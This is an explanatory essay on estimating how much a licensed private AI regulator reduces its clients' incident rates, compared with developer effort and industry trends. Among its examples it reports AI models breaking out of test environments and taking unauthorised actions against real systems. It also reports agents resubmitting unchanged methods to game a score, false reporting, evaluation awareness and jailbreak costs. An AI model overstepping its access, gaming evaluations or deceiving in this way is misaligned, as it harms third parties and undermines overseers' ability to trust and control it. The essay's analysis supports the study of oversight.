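# Separating a private AI regulator's contribution from developer effort and industry trends

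## How licensed private regulators work and why their effect must be estimated

A private AI regulator is a company or non-profit that a government licenses to set safety requirements for AI developers and check whether they meet them. The developers pay the regulator for this service. The government decides what results the oversight must produce, such as keeping accidents below a set limit, and can revoke the licence. Several American states and some members of Congress took up versions of the idea in 2026, usually under the name independent verification organization, or IVO.

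Licensed private regulation works only if governments can tell good regulators from poor ones by their results, which is difficult. If a developer's systems cause fewer incidents after a regulator starts overseeing it, the cause may be the regulator, the developer's own engineers, a better generation of models, or a change that affected every developer at once. Statisticians and economists have methods for separating these causes, and have tried them on auditors, inspectors and accreditors in other industries.

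### The regulatory market

The fullest account of the model is *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. It starts from two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and they cannot revise rules as fast as the technology changes. Industry has the knowledge, but the committees that write its standards are not accountable to voters, and many of the choices in AI safety are political ones about who bears which risk. The proposal divides the work among three parties.

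Governments choose the outcomes, which can be metrics, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators decide how to achieve them. They might write ordinary rules and inspect for compliance, but Hadfield and Clark hope for more inventive tools, such as software that detects risky driving in a car fleet's data or technology that lets the regulator modify a client's algorithms. Regulated businesses must sign a contract with a licensed regulator, though they may choose which one and may switch. The contract and the government's authorisation together give the regulator the power to impose requirements and collect fines.

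Clients are supposed to choose a regulator on cost and efficiency, not safety, because every regulator must show that its approach achieves the government's required outcomes, both to get its licence and to keep it. The government evaluates a regulator's system at the start and measures results afterwards. A regulator that fails risks suspension, new conditions or the loss of its licence. The government might then supervise only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

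That check matters because a private regulator sells its services to the firms it regulates, and Hadfield and Clark accept that it may collaborate with them "to cheat on government goals". They propose that governments monitor results and make the threat of losing the licence believable. As warnings, they cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing, whose federal oversight was underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

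The article gives three short examples of how a government could monitor results. In banking, officials could randomly sample transactions from one regulator's clients to find out how much money laundering occurs. With drones, they could try to break into the systems that a regulator's procedures are meant to protect. With self-driving cars, they could count crashes and traffic jams and, where there are too many, "assess the contribution of a particular regulator" to the excess. The bank and drone tests measure conditions among a regulator's clients, while the car test also requires the government to work out how much of the accident rate is due to the regulator. Hadfield and Clark give no method for doing this. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal first released as a preprint in December 2019, contains the same sentence and also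 gives no method.

If a regulator's clients keep accidents below the government's threshold, the public is as safe as the government demanded, whatever the cause. That seems enough to judge the clients, but it can easily mislead the government about the regulator. A regulator could pass by accepting only careful developers, while one that took on the worst developers and halved their accidents might lose its licence. If the technology improves enough across the board, every regulator passes, including one that does nothing. A government that looks only at the threshold would also never learn whether the scheme was worth its cost.

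Estimating a regulator's contribution from incident rates makes sense only for harms common enough to have a rate. When Hadfield and Clark apply their model to the most advanced AI systems, the harm is help with making biological weapons, and ideally, there will be no incidents to count. For licensing, an expert group judges whether a regulator's red-teaming, meaning its organised attempts to make a model misbehave, warrants high confidence that the model is safe from that kind of misuse.

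### What the law required by December 2026

Several American states enacted parts of this model in 2026, but none of the laws described here requires a developer to hire an overseer whose licence depends on what happens to its clients.

California has gone furthest in setting up the institution. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a law on IVOs, on 9 September 2026. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Under the enacted text of SB 813, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers do not have to engage an IVO to operate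 in the state.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. By law, these must take into account departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. An official could perhaps treat repeated disasters among an IVO's clients as a sign of incompetence, but nothing in this list requires anyone to look for them. In its annual report to the agency and the legislature, the IVO must summarize its standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application, but it need not include any figures on how its clients' systems performed.

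The bill's text as of June, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), was closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. It defined an IVO partly by its expertise in judging whether AI systems "achieve demonstrable outcomes" in safety, and it allowed a new state commission to run voluntary pilots to find out whether its standards were effective. The final law has neither provision. Losing the pilots matters more here because they could have been used to collect evidence on what oversight changes.

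From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to hire a third-party auditor every year, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which are each developer's own protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The audits don't measure outcomes, so a developer could pass every one while its incident rate rose.

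In *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly directed a state commission on technology and science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist and how people currently evaluate whether safety measures work. Judging IVOs by their results would require both answers. Connecticut has authorised a pilot. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the state will set safety outcomes, independent experts will verify whether products meet them, and participation will be voluntary for companies.

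U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. It was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July, and the legislative database LegiScan listed no further step as of early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require only "very large" developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI-related spending over three years, to retain a licensed IVO.

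Of these texts, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to a rule of attribution. It would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry out the remedy, not because of any defect in the IVO's own work.

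The bill separates the regulator's part in each failure from the developer's, with the burden of proof on the IVO. Fathom welcomed it as making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", which is fair for visible failures. But an IVO would get no credit for failures its work prevented, and the rule does not require a comparison with what would have happened under a different IVO or none.

The bill would not give outsiders the data to make that comparison either. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, but would not have to examine their effect. The Commerce Department's annual report on safety incidents would contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so an outside researcher could not sort the incidents by IVO. Department officials would receive the original reports and could probably sort them.

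### Contribution and the counterfactual

A government that wanted to license private regulators by results would start with an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as hours of use. With a raw count, a developer whose product is used for ten times as many hours would look more dangerous for that reason alone.

A regulator's contribution is the difference between a client's incident rate under that regulator and the rate the same client would have had, over the same period, under some stated alternative. Write Y(A) for the client's rate under regulator A and Y(alt) for its rate under the alternative. Then

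contribution of A = Y(A) − Y(alt),

and a negative number means that A reduced incidents. The trouble lies in the second term, which statisticians call the counterfactual. A developer either had regulator A last year or did not, and nobody can run the year again. The government observes Y(A) and has to estimate Y(alt) from something else.

There are two obvious substitutes for the incident rate a client would have had without the regulator. The first is the client's own rate before the regulator came, which works only if nothing else would have changed in the meantime. That is a lot to assume in AI, where a developer may replace its main model within a year. The second is the current rate of developers that do not have this regulator. It works only if the clients would have had the same rate as those developers without the regulator, and there are good reasons to doubt that too.

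Suppose a developer with a large safety team prefers a demanding regulator because it expects to pass and can advertise the result. It would have had few incidents under any regulator. The safety team is then a confounder, because it affects both the choice of regulator and the number of incidents. Anyone who simply compares the demanding regulator's clients with other developers will credit the regulator with the safety team's work.

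Such confounders are one source of selection, meaning differences between groups that arise because developers choose regulators or regulators choose clients. Selection is built into a regulatory market because developers' freedom to choose and switch makes regulators compete. It can bias estimates of a regulator's effect in either direction. If careless developers seek out a lenient regulator, its record will look even worse than its work deserves, whereas a regulator that turns away risky developers to protect its licence will look better than its work deserves.

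### Three alternatives

The size of a regulator's contribution is defined only relative to a specific alternative. Suppose an invented developer has 30 incidents per million hours of use under regulator A, and that its rate under each alternative is also known, although this could never happen in practice.

| What would have happened instead | Incident rate | Contribution of A |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight of this developer, with the rest of the market unchanged | 40 | −10 |
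| Oversight by another licensed regulator, B | 28 | +2 |
| No licensing of regulators anywhere in the market | 50 | −20 |

All three contributions are true at once. Regulator A is better than nothing and slightly worse than its rival, and it belongs to a scheme that does more good than A does alone. (Strictly, the −20 is the effect of the whole scheme on this client, and A can claim only a share of it.)

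The first and third rows differ because a developer without a regulator can still copy the tests and safeguards that other firms' regulators have worked out. If nobody had licensing, those would disappear too. The difference could also go the other way, if developers would have done more voluntarily had no law existed. Hadfield and Clark's main argument for regulatory markets is that such markets would draw investment and talent into new technology for regulating AI. That benefit would spread across the market, so most of it would show up only in the third comparison, which is by far the hardest to make.

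A private regulator's effect is hard to estimate when oversight is compulsory because there is no unregulated group for comparison. Under the proposal, Clark and Hadfield write, companies "would not have the option of remaining unregulated". Some partial substitutes remain. While a law is being phased in, developers covered earlier can be compared with those covered later. A law with a size threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act, would leave smaller developers out, but they differ from the largest developers in many ways besides oversight, and the larger ones among them would still need a yearly compliance audit. Comparing states or countries is also unpromising when the same models are sold everywhere. DLA Piper makes the related point that disclosure rules can have national effects even when only one state has adopted them.

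The second comparison is still possible, because a market with several licensed regulators always contains developers under A and developers under B. It also fits the decision a licensing authority faces most often. If A loses its licence, its clients have to move to another regulator, so the authority needs to know how they would fare there.

This comparison only ranks regulators. The difference between A and B is zero whether both work equally well or neither works. Hadfield and Clark want a regulator to show that its approach achieves the outcome, which a comparison with its competitors cannot establish.

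### A running example

In an invented example, twelve developers sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Four developers are clients of regulator A, and four are clients of regulator B. The law does not yet apply to the other four, so for now they are the only evidence of how developers fare without a regulator. The measure of exposure is the agent-hour, which is one agent working for one hour.

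| Group | Incidents per million agent-hours before A's oversight began | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of A | 20 | 12 |
| Developers not yet overseen | 18 | 12 |

Regulator A could advertise a fall of 40 percent among its clients, and a sceptic could reply that developers with no regulator ended up at the same rate. Both statements are accurate, but A and the sceptic use different numbers for the counterfactual. A assumes its clients would have stayed at 20 without it, even though developers elsewhere improved. The sceptic assumes they would have reached 12 anyway, but A's clients started from a worse position and might not have got there without help.

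## What besides the regulator moves a client's incident rate

A common way to separate rival causes is to write each developer's incident rate as a sum of four parts:

rate of developer i in period t = a(i) + b(t) + c × D(i,t) + e(i,t)

The developer effect, a(i), covers everything that keeps one developer's rate above or below another's year after year, such as the skill of its safety team or the danger of the tasks its customers set. The time effect, b(t), covers whatever moves all developers' rates alike in a given period, such as a new defence that everyone copies. D(i,t) equals 1 while regulator A oversees the developer and 0 while nobody does, so c is A's contribution compared with no oversight of that developer. The last term, e(i,t), is noise, much of it luck, but it also includes any change confined to one developer at one time, such as the arrival of a better head of safety.

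The sum is a simplification. A better defence is more likely to cut every rate by a third than to subtract six incidents from each. When effects are proportional, analysts usually work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A regulator may also help some clients more than others, so c is at best an average. The equation also assumes that reported incidents match actual incidents, although oversight can change how many are reported.

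### The before-and-after comparison

In the running example, the rate among regulator A's clients fell by 40 percent, from 20 to 12. Subtracting the earlier rate from the later one removes the developer effect, which is the same in both periods, and leaves

−8 = change in b + c + change in e.

That is one equation with three unknowns. Every row of this table satisfies it:

| Possible history | Change in time effect | Regulator effect | Change in noise |
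|---|---|---|---|
| A did all the work | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| The whole industry improved and A did nothing | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| A run of bad luck ended and A helped a little | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| The industry improved and A got in the way | −10 | +2 | 0 |

Measuring the 20 and the 12 more precisely would not help determine which of these histories is correct. The developer effect is also unknown because it cancels out.

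The fall from 18 to 12 among developers without a regulator makes it hard to believe that the time effect is zero, though selection limits how much we can infer from their record.

### Technical progress

AI models improve so quickly that a new generation could by itself cut a client's incident rate by 40 percent. In responses to real ChatGPT queries, with web browsing switched on, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 22.0 percent of those from its o3 model but in only 4.8 percent of those from the later gpt-5-thinking. Anthropic tests whether its models take destructive actions in live computer systems. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the results, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8 percent. A client that switched from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in the year it hired regulator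 A would probably have fewer such accidents, whatever A did.

Whether a gain of this kind belongs in the time effect, b(t), depends on who gets it. If all twelve developers in the running example build their agents on models from the same few suppliers, an upgrade reaches everyone and belongs in b(t). Safeguards against deliberate misuse have spread much less evenly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attempts to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of malicious request, for one system and over 7 hours for the other. Yet AISI found that basic, widely known attacks still worked on some recent systems. Models' capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness, and AISI attributes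 the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies spend on defence.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) supports the same conclusion. FAR.AI, a safety research group, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of making each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. The group broke two models for under $300 each but found no universal jailbreak for the other two below an estimated $14,000.

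So a good part of what looks like technical progress comes from one company's decision to spend more. The sum of effects has no term for this spending. It changes over time, so the fixed term a(i) cannot capture it, and other developers do not share it, so b(t) does not include it. The spending therefore ends up in the noise, and subtracting an industry trend will not remove it.

Automated research could make such gains more common. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and falling for jailbreaks. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. For all ten, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not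 seen. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the code is public. If developers everywhere adopt such methods, incident rates could fall with or without regulators, but test scores from small models are not enough to estimate by how much.

Test scores are an unreliable measure of the trend. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 refused to produce forbidden content about as well as GPT-5.4. In one test from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21 percent of trials when given a strong goal, against 1 percent for o3, even though o3 was more deceptive on average across the tests. Models are also getting better at noticing tests. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that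 Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Some of the improvement on tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

New abilities can push the incident rate up. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour best matched the developer's intentions, but also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave to a successor, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with its usual cyber safeguards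 disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Hacking abilities are still growing. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

The time effect can therefore be positive, in which case a before-and-after comparison understates the regulator's effect. If rates elsewhere rise from 20 to 30 while a client's stays at 20, its regulator may have prevented a third of the incidents the client would otherwise have had, but the comparison would show no improvement.

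### Changes in use, attackers and law

Dividing incidents by agent-hours corrects for how much people use a system but not for what they use it for. Suppose that agents cause 50 incidents per million hours when they make payments and 5 when they draft documents. A developer whose agents spend a third of their time on payments has a rate of 20. If customers switch to drafting until payments take up about 16 percent of the hours, the rate falls to 12. Regulator A would advertise this fall, even though nobody has made anything safer. The mix can also shift the other way. Anthropic's staff came to trust Mythos Preview with wider access and less supervision than earlier models, so an hour of its work did not carry the same exposure as an hour of theirs.

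Attackers change too, and they can target any developer's products. Open models, whose files anyone can download, are useful to them because removing the built-in refusals takes few resources. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That shift would increase attacks on every developer, but probably not equally, since criminals prefer to target agents with access to money. The more unevenly it affects developers, the less accurately b(t) describes it.

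A shared supplier can also affect many developers' incident rates at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the model it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had given it access. If several developers had used that partner's tests, one correction could have lowered all their incident counts, and each developer's regulator could have claimed credit for the improvement.

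New laws often take effect at about the same time as the regulator starts work. The Illinois audit requirement will apply to every large developer of frontier models from the same day in 2028, whichever private regulator each one has. A court ruling that made developers pay for their agents' mistakes would give all of them a reason to take more care, including those with no regulator. If a government introduces licensing and stricter liability in the same year, their effects will be very hard to separate by looking at incident rates over time.

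### Regression to the mean

Luck alone can make a regulator look effective if developers hire it just after a bad year. Suppose eight equally safe developers each have a long-run rate of 16 incidents per million agent-hours. In one year, four happen to have a rate of 20 and four a rate of 12. The boards of the first four are alarmed and hire a regulator, which does nothing useful. Luck in the next year is independent of luck in the first, so both groups should average about 16. That is a fall of 20 percent for the regulator's clients and a rise of a third for the other four. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the regulator had protected its clients while the rest of the industry became less safe.

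Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When the spread of rates stays the same from year to year, the best simple forecast of a developer's next rate is

m + r(x − m),

where x is this year's rate, m is the average across developers and r is the correlation between one year's rates and the next's. In the example all the differences are luck, so r is 0 and the forecast is simply 16. If half of the variation reflected lasting differences between developers, r would be 0.5, and a developer at 20 should expect 18.

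A result selected for being extreme usually owes part of its size to luck. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents' best score is too high because it is the largest of about 150 noisy ones. A few agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and the researchers excluded those runs. They also checked the winners on a separate test. A regulator can do the equivalent by leaving out the bad year that led the client to hire it and taking the starting level from other years, but the client's figures from three years ago may describe a product it no longer sells.

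Bad years also frighten organisations into real reform. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring after the incident in its own hacking exercise. If AISI had also been a private regulator's new client, the regulator's record would have improved because of work AISI was going to do anyway.

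### Deaths at work before and after OSHA

The rate of workplace deaths in the United States was falling long before Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. In 1933, 37 of every 100,000 workers died on the job. According to Reason's *Will Deregulation Kill Workers?*, the rate was 17 in 1970 and 3.4 in 2015. A before-and-after comparison would credit OSHA with the entire 80 percent fall since 1970, including any part that came from the earlier trend continuing.

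The *Cato Handbook for Congress* (1997) compares OSHA to a doctor who starts treating a patient two weeks after the recovery began. It argues that judging the treatment requires knowing how fast the patient would have recovered without it, and that the country has no control group to show this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants OSHA closed, has its own explanations for the fall in incident rates. The handbook's 1999 edition credits better safety technology and the move from assembly lines to office jobs, while the institute's *Abolishing OSHA* says most protection comes from state workers' compensation schemes and the right to sue.

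The earlier decline shows that the 80 percent is too generous to OSHA, but it does not prove some critics' conclusion that OSHA achieved nothing. The economist Thomas Kniesner argued in a lecture that the decline did not speed up after 1970, according to EHS Today's *Economist: OSHA and MSHA Have Failed* (2002). On Reason's figures, whether it sped up depends on whether the yearly decline is measured in deaths per 100,000 or in percentages. The yearly drop in deaths per 100,000 shrank from about 0.54 before 1970 to about 0.30 between then and 2015, while the yearly percentage decline grew from about 2.1 percent to about 3.5 percent.

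The estimate of what would have happened without OSHA depends heavily on whether the earlier trend is extended as a straight line or as a steady percentage decline. A straight line through the 1933 and 1970 figures reaches zero deaths soon after 2000, which is absurd. A steady percentage decline reaches about 6.6 deaths per 100,000 in 2015, nearly twice the actual 3.4. Even if the counts are comparable over eight decades, we can't simply credit OSHA with that gap, because technology and the mix of jobs also kept changing after 1970.

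The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to organised labour, defends OSHA by noting that death rates fell within individual industries. The rate in mining fell from 31 to 25 per 100,000 between the 1980s and 2009, and the rate in construction fell from 25 to about 11 over a similar period. A shift towards office work cannot explain why building sites became safer, but better equipment can, so the institute's claim that the 1970 law was "essential" still rests on a before-and-after comparison.

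Injuries followed a different course from deaths. The Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* reports that injury rates rose slowly in the 1960s and fell from the early 1970s. That fall seems to be better evidence that OSHA helped, but some of it may have been regression to the mean, because Congress acted after a bad decade and a mine explosion that killed 78 people. Injury rates then rose 13 percent over six years in the 1980s, with OSHA still in place.

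National totals probably cannot settle the dispute. Economists have learned more by studying individual inspections, whose measured effect varies by period. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that the effect of an OSHA inspection shrank over time and was statistically insignificant in 1992–98. They tested several explanations for the decline and could not account for it.

### Developer effort as rival and as channel

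A developer's safety work is a rival explanation for a falling incident rate if the developer would have done it without the regulator. If the regulator caused the work, it is induced effort, and the incidents it prevents are part of the regulator's contribution. A regulator probably achieves most of its results this way, since the engineers who change an AI system usually work for the developer.

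Comparing only developers that make the same effort can hide a regulator's contribution when the regulator caused that effort. Suppose that developers without a regulator employ 10 safety testers and have 16 incidents per million agent-hours. Regulator A requires its clients to employ 20 testers and does nothing else, and their rate falls to 12. A's contribution is therefore −4. But if an analyst compares A's clients only with unregulated developers that also employ 20 testers, and so also have a rate of 12, the difference is zero and A appears to have had no effect.

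In symbols, c = d + g × m, where m is the extra effort the regulator induces, g is the change in the incident rate per unit of effort, and d is the regulator's effect by other means. Holding effort constant removes g × m and leaves d. In the example, m is 10 testers, g is −0.4 and d is zero.

Even d may be wrong, because an unregulated developer that voluntarily hires 20 testers is unusual. If it hired them because its product is dangerous, its rate will be above 12 and A will look effective even if it isn't. The developer may instead have exceptionally careful managers, in which case its rate may be below 12 and A will seem to do harm.

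Adjusting for the effort a developer made before the regulator arrived is much safer, since the regulator usually cannot have caused that effort. But if a developer starts preparing as soon as it hears that oversight is coming, some of its earlier effort is due to the regulator.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a model of a regulatory market that shows whose effort a regulator can change. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good tools and staff. AI companies see that decision, then choose whether to develop safely or skip precautions and move faster. A capable regulator has some chance of catching an unsafe company (0.6 in many of the calculations), while a weak one has none. Companies follow one of three strategies. In this table, the strategies come from the model and the incident rates are invented, with 10 for safe conduct and 30 for unsafe:

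| Developer type | Rate under a weak regulator | Rate under a capable regulator | Contribution of the capable regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Safe only under a capable regulator | 30 | 10 | −20 |

A capable regulator changes the conduct of only the last type. It may still prevent some harm from an always-unsafe company by catching it and slowing it down, but the table leaves this out. A regulator whose clients are all always safe has an excellent record but contributes nothing. Its record would be the same if all its clients were safe only because of it, though its contribution would then be −20 per client. Counting violations would not tell the two cases apart either, because the regulator has no unsafe clients to catch in either one.

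A developer's type can change with its circumstances. In the model, companies behave safely without a capable regulator when the risk of disaster is high enough to deter them, and unsafely when that risk is low and the advantage of speed is large. Between those extremes, the chance of getting caught can determine whether they behave safely. If AI becomes more obviously dangerous to the companies making it, a developer that once needed a capable regulator might start behaving safely without one. The regulator's contribution would then fall to zero even though its work stayed the same. The model is theoretical, so how many real developers belong to each type is an open question.

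### Credit when both parties' work is necessary

Often neither the regulator nor the developer could have prevented an incident alone. AISI's testers find a way past a model's safeguards and the company repairs them; without the repair the discovery prevents nothing, and without the discovery there may be nothing to repair. Suppose that regulator A finds flaws its client would have missed, and the client fixes them:

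| | Developer does not fix flaws | Developer fixes known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A does not look for flaws | 20 | 20 |
| A looks for flaws | 20 | 12 |

Without A's work, the rate would be 20 incidents per million agent-hours instead of 12, so A's contribution is −8. The same is true of the developer's repairs, so the developer's contribution is also −8. Together they seem to have prevented 16 incidents per million agent-hours, but the rate fell by only 8.

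The opposite can happen when the regulator's and developer's work overlaps. If the developer's own testers would have found the same flaws as the regulator, the rate would still be 12 if only one of them had looked, but 20 if neither had. Each party then contributes nothing when measured with the other's search in place.

No percentage split is therefore uniquely correct. If we count A's work first and the repairs second, the developer gets credit for the whole fall, and reversing the order gives all the credit to A. Averaging over both orders, a rule economists call the Shapley value, gives each party half. That is a reasonable way to share a bonus, but the half is a convention about fairness, and no further data on incidents could show that the true share was 60 percent.

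We can calculate A's contribution without any such rule if we specify what the developer would have done in A's absence. If the flaws would have stayed hidden, the client's rate would have been 20, and A's contribution is −8. If the developer would have hired its own testers and reduced the rate to 17, A's contribution is −5, even though A found every flaw and the developer made every repair.

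## How oversight changes the number of incidents that get counted

The calculations so far have assumed that incident counts are complete. In practice, a government sees only the incidents that someone noticed and reported:

reported incidents = true incidents × p

A regulator can change both the number of incidents that occur and p, the probability that someone discovers and reports an incident. An inspector who reads a client's logs may help the client prevent some incidents, and will probably also find some that the client would have missed.

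### How a useful regulator can look harmful

Suppose that a developer has 100 incidents a year and reports half of them. The table shows what might happen in an equally busy year under two invented regulators:

| | True incidents | Share detected and reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before oversight | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Under a diligent regulator | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| Under a lax regulator | 110 | 30% | 33 |

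The diligent regulator prevents a fifth of the incidents, but reports rise by a fifth, from 50 to 60, because a larger share of the remaining incidents is reported. Reports would have fallen only if that share had stayed below 62.5 percent. Under the lax regulator, safety gets worse but reports fall by a third. A government that ranked the two regulators by reported incidents would therefore wrongly renew the lax one's licence.

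The fall from 20 to 12 among regulator A's clients in the running example could come about the same way. If those clients reported 80 percent of their incidents before A arrived and 48 percent afterwards, their true rate was 25 per million agent-hours throughout. A could have caused this without hiding anything, by defining an incident more narrowly or no longer asking for reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists the type of incident, the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters among the ways these systems differ. A private regulator that writes its clients' rules could change all three. If its licence depends on the count, both the regulator and the clients who pay it have a reason to want a low p.

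The number of incidents a company counts depends on how it searches for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company carried out in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff searched 141,006 test runs and found three of the four break-ins by Claude models described earlier. The earliest of the three was from April, and nobody at the company had known about any of them. Staff found the fourth, from January, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. If a regulator had started work at Anthropic that July, the company's count of such break-ins would have gone from zero to four with no change in how its models behaved.

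Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A wide enough search can perhaps bring p close to 1 for serious incidents, if they leave the kind of trace the search is designed to detect.

### Blood clots in hospitals

Medical researchers call this problem surveillance bias. Their main example is venous thromboembolism, a blood clot that forms in a vein and can travel to the lungs. Many of these clots cause no obvious symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which trauma patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86 percent of the clots that the scans found.

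*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2013) tested whether American hospitals' clot rates reflected the quality of their care or how often they scanned for clots. It used Medicare claims for 954,926 discharges after 11 kinds of major surgery at 2,786 hospitals, and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, adjusted for patients' risk. The group that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots, adjusted the same way.

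That pattern alone doesn't prove bias, because doctors scan when they suspect a clot, so more clots could have led to more scanning. Bilimoria and colleagues therefore also looked at prevention. They scored hospitals on size, accreditations and participation in quality programmes. Top-scoring hospitals followed the guidelines for preventing clots slightly more often than bottom-scoring ones (95.5 against 93.3 percent), but recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients against 4.8. Large hospitals may treat sicker patients in ways that the risk adjustment missed, which could explain part of the gap. More thorough checking for clots probably explains much of the rest, so judging hospital accreditors by these figures could wrongly suggest that accreditation causes clots.

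Medicare nonetheless counts clots around the time of surgery towards a safety score used in its pay-for-performance programmes, which can affect up to 2 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments, according to *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care*. Some defenders of the clot measure say it works for its original purpose of helping hospitals decide where to look for problems. AI incident reports might be useful in the same limited way, by helping a government decide where to investigate.

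### Detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method for separating violations from their detection and named it in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). The method fits two equations to the same data, one for how much wrongdoing occurs and one for how much of it the inspector finds.

*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied the method to audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The first equation predicted each taxpayer's evasion from income, tax rate, occupation and similar traits. The second predicted the fraction of that evasion the examiner would find, based on the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return, and a separate effect for each of the 43 examiners a year who had handled at least 15 cases. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers and one finds twice as much evasion,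 the model attributes the difference to detection.

Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of all evasion, so each dollar found implied nearly two dollars evaded. On that basis, he put the total tax gap for 1987 at $83.7 billion. The IRS estimated $84.9 billion, based largely on a study in which examiners rechecked returns using records that the first examiners had lacked. Because the two methods were so different, their agreement is good evidence for the general size of the estimate.

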